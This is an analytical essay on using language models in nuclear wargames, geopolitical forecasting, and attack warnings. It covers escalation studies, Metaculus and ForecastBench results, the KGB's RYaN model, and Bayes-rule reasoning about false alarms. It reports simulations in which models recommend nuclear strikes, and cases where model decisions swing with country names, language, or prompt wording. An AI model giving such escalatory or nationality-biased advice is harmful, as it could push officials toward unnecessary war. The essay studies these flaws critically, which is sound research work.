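There are at least three explanations for why models escalate in simulations. Payne attributes it mainly to the models and how companies train them. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute it to the texts the models learn from. Books on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve at length but have much less about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts rarely reach the training data.

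League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that models escalate because of how the games are designed. The researchers, both at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had models play two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The models wrote their own moves, set their own goals, and avoided war. They still avoided it after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The game turned nuclear when the researchers then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

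League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say their results can't settle the matter. Their games differed from Payne's in at least two ways: the models could choose their moves freely and had no assigned goals. League and Dawson don't know which difference prevented escalation. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying only those two features.

The explanations are compatible. A model may have learned from strategy books that a state with a vital goal should threaten its rival, but act on this only when a game gives it such a goal. Payne's results also count against game design as the only explanation, since different models behaved differently under the same rules. In one scenario, about the loyalty of allies, a game between Claude and Gemini reached a threat against cities within 16 turns, while GPT-5.2 playing itself went 40 turns without a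 nuclear strike.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) provides more controlled evidence on game design. In each period of a simple game, each player chooses to attack or do nothing. A player does best by attacking a passive rival, second best when both do nothing, third best when both attack, and worst by doing nothing while the other attacks. Chupilkin ran 80 games of each version, using four models.

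| Version of the game | Share of games ending in war |
|---|---|
| Two players who don't know how long the game will last | 65% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players who know there are exactly 10 periods | 100% |
| Two players who can send public messages | 42.5% |

Each change had the effect predicted by international relations theory. For example, when the end is known in advance, nobody has a reason to hold back in the last period, so nobody has a reason to hold back in the period before it, and so on back to the start. But this argument probably appears many times in the models' training data, so they may be repeating the theory rather than independently supporting it. League and Dawson saw a crude case of such repetition in a set of Napoleonic games, in which France always invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of earlier events. Chupilkin presents the method as a way to explore theories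 and does not claim that the results apply to real states.

What makes a model escalate matters more for predicting an adversary than how often it escalates. A real government's choices should depend on its goals, its deadlines and the number of its rivals, but the models' choices change with the settings of an analyst's software.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera's experiment with a small model from the French company Mistral. They varied the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. Lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly 0 cut the average escalation score by 48%, from 6.37 to 3.33. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting, with the temperature still at 1, cut the score by 57%, to 2.76. This instruction added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, and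 with it the model stopped using nuclear weapons.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature. Their result is encouraging for officials who want advice that doesn't lean toward war, although they tested only one model and ran each version ten times. It is discouraging for officials who want to predict an adversary, because if a single instruction can more than halve every country's aggression in the game, an analyst can make the adversary look peaceful or dangerous without learning anything about it.

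The language of the prompt can also change a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* describes a test in which nine models advised a state after nine fixed rounds of escalation. Only that state had nuclear weapons, and launching them would win the game. The researchers changed only the language. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which reviews this work, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. That paper also cites research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again unchanged, changed the models' decisions.

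A small, informal test suggests that country names and model versions also affect a model's decisions. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 decided whether to destroy an enemy missile battery, which would save 1,000 of its own civilians and kill 1,000 of the enemy's. It struck in 10 of 12 runs when it played the United States against China, but never when the two countries were swapped and the rest of the text stayed the same. An American official who used this model to play China might badly underestimate the danger of a Chinese strike.

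Real governments differ, so a model may be right to treat China and the United States differently. However, Fitoussi also varied the nationality of the enemy civilians, and this made a large difference in Sonnet 5.5 but not in Opus 5.5, another model from the same company. At least one of the two must be wrong about how nationality affects such decisions, and the simulation can't show which.

### Can a wargame do without people?

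Panda and Reddie argue that games played only by language models are not really wargames, because the purpose of a wargame is to study human judgment. Organizers want to know why players ignored a warning, or whether discussing a decision in a group made them more aggressive. They learn this partly by questioning the players afterward. Panda and Reddie think games between models show how models behave but reveal little about a nuclear crisis between human leaders.

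Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, writes that people hold grudges and forget things in wargames, as they do in real conflicts. A language model has no history with the other players and can draw on far more information than even a well-read official remembers.

These are good reasons to doubt that a model can stand in for a leader, but some of them also apply to human players. A NATO attaché playing Putin, for example, has not lived Putin's life either. Accuracy is a stronger argument for using human players. Green's role-players did far better than chance on disguised conflicts, and none of the studies above tested models in a comparable way.

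League and Dawson reply that teams of people and AI systems may make future decisions, in which case anyone who wants to understand those decisions will have to study the AI systems too. League and Dawson would judge AI players against human players, who also have biases and are expensive to bring together more than a few times. Models can play hundreds of games in hours, and researchers can control what each player knows.

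Those hundreds of games are not hundreds of independent opinions. League and Dawson compare a biased model to a scale with a butcher's thumb on it, which gives the same wrong weight however often the customer checks. If 80 of 100 runs end in war, 80% is the rate for that model with that prompt, and different wording might produce 40%.

A more modest defense of simulations is that they can help officials find adversary responses that their staff has overlooked. Officials don't have to assume that any of these responses is likely, and a bad suggestion does little harm if people discard it. This worked fairly well in the Arctic game when the model invented a legal basis for Russia's presence and the attachés had to work out how to answer it. Panda and Reddie accept a similar role for language models, as assistants that help human players think through what an adversary might do.

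*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* reports on an emergency planning project in which researchers found that simulations could become useful under certain conditions. But they note that national security strategy often lacks stable, observable baselines against which to check the results.

Matlin (2026) argues in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that no such wargame should inform policy or crisis response without a documented safety case that others can audit. Among other concerns, Matlin warns that a language model may determine both what a government attempts and what happens as a result. Rivera's simulation worked this way, with a model updating the state of the world after each day. If the model wrongly predicts that a blockade will make the other side surrender, the simulated blockade will succeed, and an official reading the results may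 take them as evidence that a real one would too.

Matlin also warns of a "failure of strategic imagination," which would weaken even the modest case for using models to explore options. In Payne's games, no model made a concession, so an official looking for an offer the adversary might accept would have found none. In the Arctic game, Russia never made a nuclear threat, so the attachés never had to decide how to answer one.

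## Language models scored against what happened

Payne's invented crises have no real outcomes, so researchers have to use real events to measure a model's accuracy. They can ask a model to forecast something that hasn't happened yet, or they can have it replay a past crisis or vote and compare its answers with the record. On open questions, the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the best human ones by the end of 2026. Replays provide much weaker evidence, because the outcome was usually in the models' training data.

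### How the forecasting tests work

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which uses two kinds of questions. The institute generates "dataset" questions automatically from data such as share prices, economic indicators and the ACLED database of armed conflicts. It takes "market" questions from forecasting platforms, including Metaculus and Polymarket. As the research group Epoch AI points out, the models can't have learned the answers in training, because nobody knows them when the models make their forecasts.

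Entrants may search the web and combine several models. The top AI system in July 2026, built by Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and discards irrelevant or old results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability.

ForecastBench compares these systems with people only indirectly. Superforecasters last answered its questions in 2024, and the newest systems have not answered any of those questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute therefore adjusts Brier scores for the difficulty of the questions. In simplified form, if superforecasters beat an older model by 0.02 on the 2024 questions, and a new system beats the same model by 0.02 on the 2026 questions, the superforecasters and the new system are rated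 equally accurate. This could overstate the new system's accuracy if the older model has become less accurate as its training data have aged.

Metaculus compares people and AI directly. Wilson (2026) reports in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* that Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament had 173 AI forecasters, or bots. Ten professional forecasters ("Pros") with outstanding records on the site answered 99 of the same questions. The Pros had three days for each question, and the bots forecast in the last 90 minutes of that period without seeing the Pros' forecasts.

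Metaculus then combined the forecasts of the ten Pros and those of a team of ten bots. It chose the bots by their results on 198 other questions, so it couldn't favor bots that had merely been lucky on the 99. For each question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(*b* ÷ *p*)

where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to what actually happened. If the Pros gave it 80% and the bots 72%, the bots score −10.5. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well.

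### The bots catch up

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval | Bots' probability for the actual outcome, compared with the Pros' |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% lower |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 9% lower |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% lower |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 18% lower |
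| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 | 0.3% lower |

The summer scores come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1. The last column converts the scores into probabilities, and the summer interval is derived from the published average and significance test. The interval is consistent with a modest lead by either side, but the bots' improvement since mid-2025 is far too large to be luck.

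In the spring, the Pros beat the bots on 64% of the questions, but the average obscures this because the bots often won by larger margins. If each side had been equally likely to win each question, a split that uneven would have occurred less than 1% of the time, so the Pros may have been better on a typical question. The Pros also did slightly better on yes-or-no questions, the usual format for asking whether a government will attack or sign an agreement, while the bots did better on numerical ones. These differences are small, and Metaculus warns against reading much into them.

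Individually, nine of the ten Pros still outscored every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer.

ForecastBench shows a similar trend. In October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. The median forecast from members of the public had fallen from second to 22nd in the ranking over the previous year. By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had probably caught up with superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system was the first named entrant to rank above superforecasters on market questions.

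Much of the evidence that language models match superforecasters comes from tests that found no statistically significant difference between them. If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google systems, the figure was between 14% and 16%, which is consistent with their being equally accurate or somewhat less accurate.

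Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute compared improving AI systems with "a frozen human baseline." The company has an obvious interest in the result, but the institute concedes that its comparison becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026. The Metaculus results don't have this problem, because the Pros and the bots answered the same questions at the same time.

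### Can AI forecasters beat the market price?

On market questions, ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price. That price is a crowd forecast they could copy, which makes it a natural baseline. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), examined the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench as of August 11. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the market price.

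No entrant demonstrably beat the price. If all 527 entrants were exactly as good as the price, about 26 would still pass an ordinary 5% test by luck, so Dominus required stronger evidence than for a single comparison. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to passing the stricter test.

An official could therefore have done about as well on these questions by looking up the market price. AI forecasters might be more useful where no market exists, as in a secret negotiation, but scores achieved with access to the price don't show how well the entrants would do without it.

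Pooling many bots didn't help either. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than the team of ten. Many of the bots were weak, and many probably made the same errors. In a spring survey of bot makers, the ten most successful respondents all said their bots used recent versions of OpenAI's GPT-5. A government that consults five products built on the same model may therefore learn little more than it would from one.

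### Questions about what governments will do

None of these scores specifically measures how well models predict governments' decisions. Metaculus's questions range from geopolitics and nuclear risks to sports and cryptocurrencies, and Metaculus broke down its spring results by question format, not by subject. ForecastBench's conflict questions are closer to the topic. But a question about whether a country will have more battles next month than in an average month is mostly about trends, so a model can answer it well without knowing what any leader intends.

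de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, gives examples of what AI forecasters do well. For one question in the Metaculus Cup, a public tournament, a bot read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the pope's travel plans. De Neufville works with the company that made the bot, Preseen, and thinks that AI's main advantage is the ability to do a week of human research in half an hour. This should help with anything a government reveals publicly, but much less with a decision that only a few people know about.

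In late August, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup. De Neufville compares such results to exhibition matches because these tournaments are not strict head-to-head tests.

Leaders often want to know how an adversary would respond to a particular policy. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters on such conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The models have improved since then, but experts who spoke to Alexander in November thought they were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. The institute was working on a new test.

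Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose a government tends to send an aircraft carrier to the most dangerous crises:

| Type of crisis | Share in which it sends a carrier | Chance of attack with a carrier | Chance of attack without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Mild | 20% | 2% | 4% |

The carrier makes an attack less likely in both types of crisis. But if the two types are equally common, 24% of the crises with a carrier end in an attack, compared with 11% of those without one. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who didn't know the type of crisis would give a higher chance of attack if the carrier sailed, and an official might wrongly conclude that sending it was provocative.

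A forecaster can reduce this problem by also accounting for the severity of the crisis and other things that affect both the policy and the outcome. With AI, forecasting hundreds of such combinations takes little effort. To test whether the results are right, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens, which they can't do with a real crisis.

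### Why a model can replay a crisis it couldn't have predicted

Researchers can test a language model by replaying past crises, hundreds of which have known outcomes, but the model may have already seen those outcomes in training, a problem called leakage. A language model learns by predicting the next words in its training texts, which include many accounts of famous crises. Accounts of July 1914 usually mention the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, then Austria's ultimatum to Serbia, and then the declarations of war. A model that has learned this sequence can continue it correctly when a researcher describes the assassination and asks what Austria will do.

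The same model may have no useful way to predict the next crisis, because it relies on memorized outcomes and its training data contains no account of how that crisis ends. League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, with their inevitable invasion of Russia, are an example of this memorization.

Researchers often hide the names of the countries and leaders, which helps, but a model can still recognize a case from details such as an heir's murder followed by an ultimatum from a declining empire to a small neighbor. Changing more details makes the case harder to recognize, but it can also remove information that a forecaster at the time would have used. Asking the model whether it recognizes the case is not enough, because knowledge of the outcome might influence its forecast even if it can't name the crisis. A description written with hindsight may also give away the outcome, as may have happened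 in Green's experiments with people.

A better approach is to test a model on events that happened after its training data end. Researchers then have to check that later updates to the model didn't add newer information and that its search tools don't return pages written after the event. They also have to keep replacing the cases, since a newer model's training data may include them. Forecasts of unresolved questions avoid most of these problems, so results from ForecastBench and Metaculus deserve more weight than results from replays.

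### Replaying the world wars and UN votes

WarAgent, a 2023 project by Wenyue Hua and colleagues, is the best-known replay of a major war. Language models played the great powers before the First and Second World Wars, as well as states in ancient China. Each model received a profile of its country and could send messages, form alliances, mobilize or declare war. The researchers disguised the countries' names. The models reproduced some of the main historical alliances and mobilizations.

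Leakage from training data could explain part of that success, because these events are among the most written about in history. The profiles also gave the models a lot of information about each country's rivalries and policies. A useful baseline would be to predict that countries fight alongside their treaty partners. For 1914, that rule correctly puts France with Russia and Germany with Austria-Hungary, but it is wrong about Italy, which stayed neutral at first. A simulation would have to beat this baseline for its agreement with history to be evidence of foresight. The models used in 2023 are also long out of date.

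UN votes offer many more cases. *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (Liang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on Security Council records from 1994 to 2024. The models cast a country's vote on a draft resolution or predict whether the council will adopt it. Most drafts that come to a vote pass, partly because sponsors often hold back those that would fail, so a model should have to beat a rule that always predicts adoption. The results of older votes may also be in a model's training data.

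Negotiation contests between AI programs measure how good a deal a program can get, not whether it can predict where two governments will settle. A better test would have language models predict the terms of EU laws still under negotiation and compare their errors with those of the weighted mean, a baseline that has beaten most bargaining models. Because the laws would not yet be settled, the outcomes couldn't be in the models' training data.

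### The Greenland study

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, May 2026) simulated US pressure to acquire Greenland. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games of five rounds each. With a neutral prompt, 10.7% of the models' actions were escalatory, such as military threats or economic pressure. The share rose to 28.6% when the prompt presented a US acquisition as a real possibility, and was 10.9% when the prompt emphasized international law and Greenland's right to self-determination.

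Adl and Williams say they compare the models' behavior with existing data on crises, and they cite the International Crisis Behavior data set, which covers crises since the end of the First World War. But their five main results compare models and prompts with each other, not with governments' decisions. They also acknowledge that no people played the same game. The study therefore gives no accuracy rate for predicting what Denmark or the United States will do.

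The data also have a serious problem. Adl and Williams classify 1,160 of the 3,615 game files as mock runs, which came from a stand-in program instead of real calls to the models, and another 270 as uncertain. They classify none of the Danish or Chinese games as real, so they base their main conclusions on the English ones. However, the number of actions in their English sample matches the total for all 2,572 English games, including 317 that they classify as mock.

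The researchers could not confirm that the Danish and Chinese games were real, which undermines one of the paper's more striking findings. The United States gained concessions without coercion in 58 games, and Adl and Williams credit the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 with a consistent strategy for doing this in 32 of them. But 49 of the 58 games were in Danish or Chinese, so at least 23 of DeepSeek's 32 successes came from games that may not have been real. The increase in escalation in the English games is harder to dismiss because most of those games were real, but it is evidence only of how the models respond to a prompt and doesn't show how governments respond to threats.

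### Measuring a model's preferences

The Critical Foreign Policy Decisions benchmark measures what language models recommend in a crisis, not how accurately they predict what governments will do. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, developed it with the company Scale AI in 2025. Researchers give a model crisis scenarios with multiple-choice answers and count how often it recommends escalating or de-escalating. Adl and Williams note that the models' recommendations varied with the country in the scenario.

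These questions have no correct answers, and the benchmark measures "diplomatic preferences," in the words of its subtitle. If one model recommends force in 40% of the scenarios and another in 20%, an official learns that the first is more hawkish, but not which model would better predict China's response to a blockade. The more hawkish model might even predict better, if it could keep its recommendations separate from its predictions of what others will do.

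The benchmark is still useful for choosing an adviser. An official who knows that a model tends to recommend force can discount that advice. To test accuracy, researchers would have to replace the benchmark's invented scenarios with real decisions that governments made after the model's training data ended.

### What a search of the literature found

*The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) searched for public research that evaluates AI systems on foreign policy tasks. The search covered 79,954 records, mostly titles and abstracts, published between 2018 and April 2026, and found 12 relevant papers. Seven used games such as Diplomacy and Civilization as substitutes for foreign policy, and five dealt with it directly.

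The five papers include the wargame studies by Rivera's and Lamparth's groups, which used fictional crises. Judging by their titles, the others concern the safety of military decision aids, bias about territorial disputes, and whether models balance national interests with ethics. None appears to test how accurately AI predicts governments' decisions.

The true number of relevant papers may be much higher than 12. Pozniak and Sania checked 500 excluded records for papers that their search terms had missed and found none. But even if 0.6% of the excluded records were relevant, a random sample of 500 would contain no relevant papers about 5% of the time. There were more than 78,000 excluded records, so a rate of 0.6% would mean over 400 missed papers. The conclusion that such research is scarce would still hold.

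Pozniak and Sania also explain why good tests are hard to build. The tests would need records of real diplomacy, which governments are reluctant to release. Researchers can't observe what would have happened under a different policy, and the parties may misrepresent what they want. Existing studies also measure success in such different ways that their results are hard to compare.

They recommend testing AI on smaller tasks, such as detecting signs of escalation, and scoring it on calibration and false alarms. They also suggest comparing people working alone, AI working alone and the two together. Governments may already be running such tests in secret, as the CIA did with Bueno de Mesquita's model. If so, the public record understates what officials know about these systems.

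## What an error rate means for leaders in a crisis

Governments have used computer models to judge whether an adversary might attack, even when nobody could test those models on real attacks. The best-documented case is a Soviet program from the last decade of the Cold War.

### The KGB's model of a surprise attack

In the 1970s the KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence service, built a computer model to warn of an American nuclear first strike. The program is known as RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack." Most of the public information about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a formerly secret review by the U.S. President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board.

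The model scored the Soviet Union's combined economic, military and political power against that of the United States, which was fixed at 100. The KGB's experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from attack at 60, though they preferred 70. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. Below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The board cites a report that the Soviet Union would then have attacked first within a few weeks.

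The score combined about 40,000 weighted items, based on the factors that the Soviets believed had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the Politburo reportedly received the results once a month.

The low score may have been roughly right. US intelligence simulations later suggested that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed. But the score measured power, not intentions. The KGB's analysts treated it as a warning because they assumed that the United States might attack if it gained decisive superiority. Better data would have made the score more accurate, but it would not have made that assumption more accurate.

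### What KGB officers reported

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its senior officers that the Reagan administration was preparing for war and made detecting a nuclear attack their top priority. In February 1983, headquarters told KGB stations in NATO countries to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing. According to the National Security Archive (2018), a research group that publishes declassified documents, the officers had to check blood banks, civil defense shelters and the activities of church leaders.

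By 1986 the list had grown to 292 signs of a coming attack, including activity in the White House parking lot. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, analyzes the list, which survived in East German files. Some signs, such as the mass slaughter of cattle, reflected how the Soviet bloc itself would have prepared for war. A real attack might not have produced them, because about a third of US strategic nuclear forces were on permanent alert.

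The KGB officers in London who worked on RYaN did not believe an attack was near, according to the board, but they sent what Moscow wanted. In March 1984 they took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and cabled it to Moscow, marked "of strategic importance." When they reported a local campaign for blood donors, headquarters praised the report as especially interesting. Moscow's fears led to more reports, which added to those fears, so the number of warnings depended partly on how hard Moscow pressed for them.

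Fischer found no evidence that the KGB or its East German partners had ranked the 292 signs, given them numerical weights or decided how many would indicate an attack. This seems to contradict the board's account of weighted data, but the board may be describing the program's model of overall strength, and Fischer its checklist of war preparations. Fischer also concluded that the two services never fully addressed the risk of a false alarm.

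### How far Soviet leaders relied on RYaN

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which its headquarters practiced the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The Soviet bloc had never reacted so strongly to one of these exercises. Its forces moved nuclear weapons by helicopter to the units that would use them and suspended all flights except intelligence missions for a week. The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that Soviet military leaders may have seriously feared a real attack under cover of the exercise.

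RYaN's role in this is doubtful. The board was unsure how much the model influenced the Politburo and saw no evidence that Soviet leaders based any contingency plans on it. The historian Simon Miles goes further, arguing from East German and Czechoslovak archives that RYaN was still a research project that many of its users distrusted. A month before the exercise, a senior KGB official told the East Germans that the KGB had yet to make the "central and fundamental decisions" about RYaN. Miles found no sign that Soviet-bloc leaders considered striking first.

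The evidence that Soviet leaders were afraid is much stronger than the evidence that a computer caused their fear. The National Security Archive disputes the view that the war scare was a myth, and its Soviet documents show that the fear reached the Politburo, but it reports no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent. The KGB's archives have never been generally open to scholars, and historians have not found a RYaN report from November 1983.

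Those leaders also had their own views. In 1981 Andropov told East Germany's security minister that the Americans were preparing for war but did not want to start one, and added, "Maybe I am wrong." In May 1983 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the Politburo that the United States would not dare use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason.

RYaN lasted until 1991. Vadim Bakatin, the last KGB chairman, said it had been reduced to regular reports that one country or another did not intend to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days. Those reports were all correct, but anyone who always predicted peace would have been right just as often.

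### Simulated leaders in use today

CIA analysts can now talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers, according to a *New York Times* report reprinted in The Star as *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025). The agency had spent two years developing the chatbot, which helps with the older work of profiling leaders to predict their behavior. Nover's *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?* quotes the CIA's chief technology officer praising how quickly and cheaply the agency had deployed it.

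The CIA does not appear to have published any comparison between the chatbot's answers and what the real leaders did, though it may have made one in secret. Without such a comparison, an analyst cannot know whether the chatbot predicts better than the written profile. A fluent answer in a president's voice may also seem better founded than a profile that contains the same guesses.

The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch think tank, has a public system of this kind. Its *ARENA* (2026) simulates leaders using psychological profiles based on ratings by political psychologists. In its first large study, seven simulated leaders responded to the breakdown of a hypothetical ceasefire in Ukraine. The researchers combined four possible triggers with four outside shocks, such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, and ran each of the 16 scenarios ten times.

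Ten runs are too few for a precise rate. If a scenario escalated in five of its ten runs, the simulation's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. HCSS does not appear to have compared ARENA's results with leaders' real decisions, and it says ARENA "is not a forecasting tool." But HCSS also says the system shows which leaders drive escalation and which restrain it, and an official who applied those findings to the real leaders would be using ARENA to forecast.

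### What a warning from a 90% accurate model means

Suppose a government has a model that gives a warning before 90% of attacks and gives no warning in 90% of crises that end without one. Suppose also that 2% of crises like the present one end in an attack. Out of 1,000 such crises, 20 end in an attack, and the model gives a warning in 18 of them. It also gives a warning in 98 of the 980 that end without one. So only 18 of the 116 warnings, or 15.5%, come before an attack.

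The general formula is Bayes's rule:

chance of attack after a warning = *bh* ÷ (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The base rate *b* is the share of such crises that end in an attack. The detection rate *h* is the share of attacks that the model warns of, and the false-alarm rate *f* is the share of peaceful crises in which it warns of an attack. The table keeps *h* at 90% and *f* at 10% and changes only *b*.

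| Base rate | Chance of attack after a warning | Chance of attack with no warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 15.5% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 79% | 4.5% |

A president who heard that the model was 90% accurate might think a warning meant a 90% chance of attack. At a base rate of 2%, that would overstate the danger almost sixfold. The modelers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1.8% before a warning meant an even chance of attack.

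The model is still useful because a warning raises the estimated probability of an attack to nearly eight times its previous level, and the absence of a warning lowers it to about a ninth.

This correction applies to warnings, not to well-calibrated probabilities, which already reflect the base rate. An adviser therefore needs to know what a model's accuracy figure measures. The CIA's figure of about 90% for Bueno de Mesquita's first model is neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate for attacks, so an adviser can't use it in the formula.

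### When a warning justifies action

Whether a 15.5% chance of attack is high enough to act on depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *C* be the cost of acting when no attack was coming and *L* the extra loss from failing to act when one was. If the chance of attack is *p*, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, and waiting has an expected cost of *pL*. Acting is better when *pL* is larger than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means that

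*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

Suppose the action is a minor precaution, such as calling air defense crews back from leave. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and being caught unprepared does 20, the threshold for acting is a risk of 1/21, or about 5%. A warning that puts the risk at 15.5% justifies the precaution, because the expected harm is 0.8 units from acting and 3.1 from waiting.

If the action is a preemptive strike, a false alarm means starting an unnecessary war. If the harm from that mistake is rated at 50 and the harm from failing to strike before a real attack at 100, a strike is justified only when the probability of an attack is above 33%. The same warning does not justify a strike, because the expected harm is 42 from striking and 15.5 from waiting.

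A precaution is riskier than it seems if the adversary can see it and may mistake it for preparation to attack. Suppose the air defense alert has a 5% chance of provoking a war that would not otherwise happen, and that such a war would mean a loss of 100 units. The expected loss from a false alarm then rises from 1 unit to 6, and the threshold rises to 23%, so the alert is no longer worthwhile. With these numbers, that happens once the chance of provoking a war exceeds about 2.7%.

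American officers faced this choice during Able Archer. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw that Warsaw Pact forces were on heightened alert and advised against raising American readiness in response. The board thought the officers in charge had acted correctly, but on instinct, because nobody had told them the Soviets might fear an attack.

In two 1984 estimates, US intelligence agencies said that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The board criticized the agencies for offering a single strong conclusion and recommended listing each plausible explanation of an adversary's behavior, with its rough probability and the danger of wrongly rejecting it. The reasoning is the same as in the formula, because even if Soviet alarm was probably propaganda, the United States had much more to lose by ignoring real fear than by taking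 propaganda too seriously.

Leaders have to estimate the harms that go into the formula, and fear can change their estimates. If a government believes that an enemy's first strike would destroy its ability to retaliate, it may put the harm from waiting at 450 instead of 100. The threshold for a preemptive strike then falls to 10%, and the same 15.5% warning seems to justify one. Horowitz (2026) expects nuclear powers with less confidence in their ability to retaliate to be more likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways. These governments would also have the lowest thresholds for acting on a false alarm.

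AI could also distort leaders' estimates of the harm a mistaken strike would do. Calabria (2026), in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, warns that overconfident leaders may think an enemy's nuclear forces are more vulnerable to a first strike than they are. A mistaken strike would then seem less harmful, which would lower the threshold for attack even further.

### Do people trust AI advice too much or too little?

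Even accurate advice helps only if officials give it the right weight. Automation bias is excessive trust in a system, and algorithm aversion is unjustified distrust of one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes a case of algorithm aversion. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

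In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those who knew a little tended to trust it too much. This bias leveled off among the best informed.

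In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier study. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. The advice was correct in about half of those trials. Looking only at trials with wrong advice and adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that the cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%.

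Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion was far more common than bias. These figures probably exaggerate aversion. Given the design, cadets should have received AI advice about 524 times in the easier rounds. The analysis covers 516 trials, so it seems to include nearly all of them, even those in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept her answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

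The cadets may not be typical soldiers either. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training was "probably not representative of the average military right now."

Other studies differ on which error is more common. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. It found strong aversion to the AI's advice, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, though explaining the advice reduced the aversion. An undergraduate thesis summarized in *AI-nuclear integration* found automation bias in a nuclear crisis. Its participants were in a position like that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in September 1983 that a satellite warning of American missiles was false.

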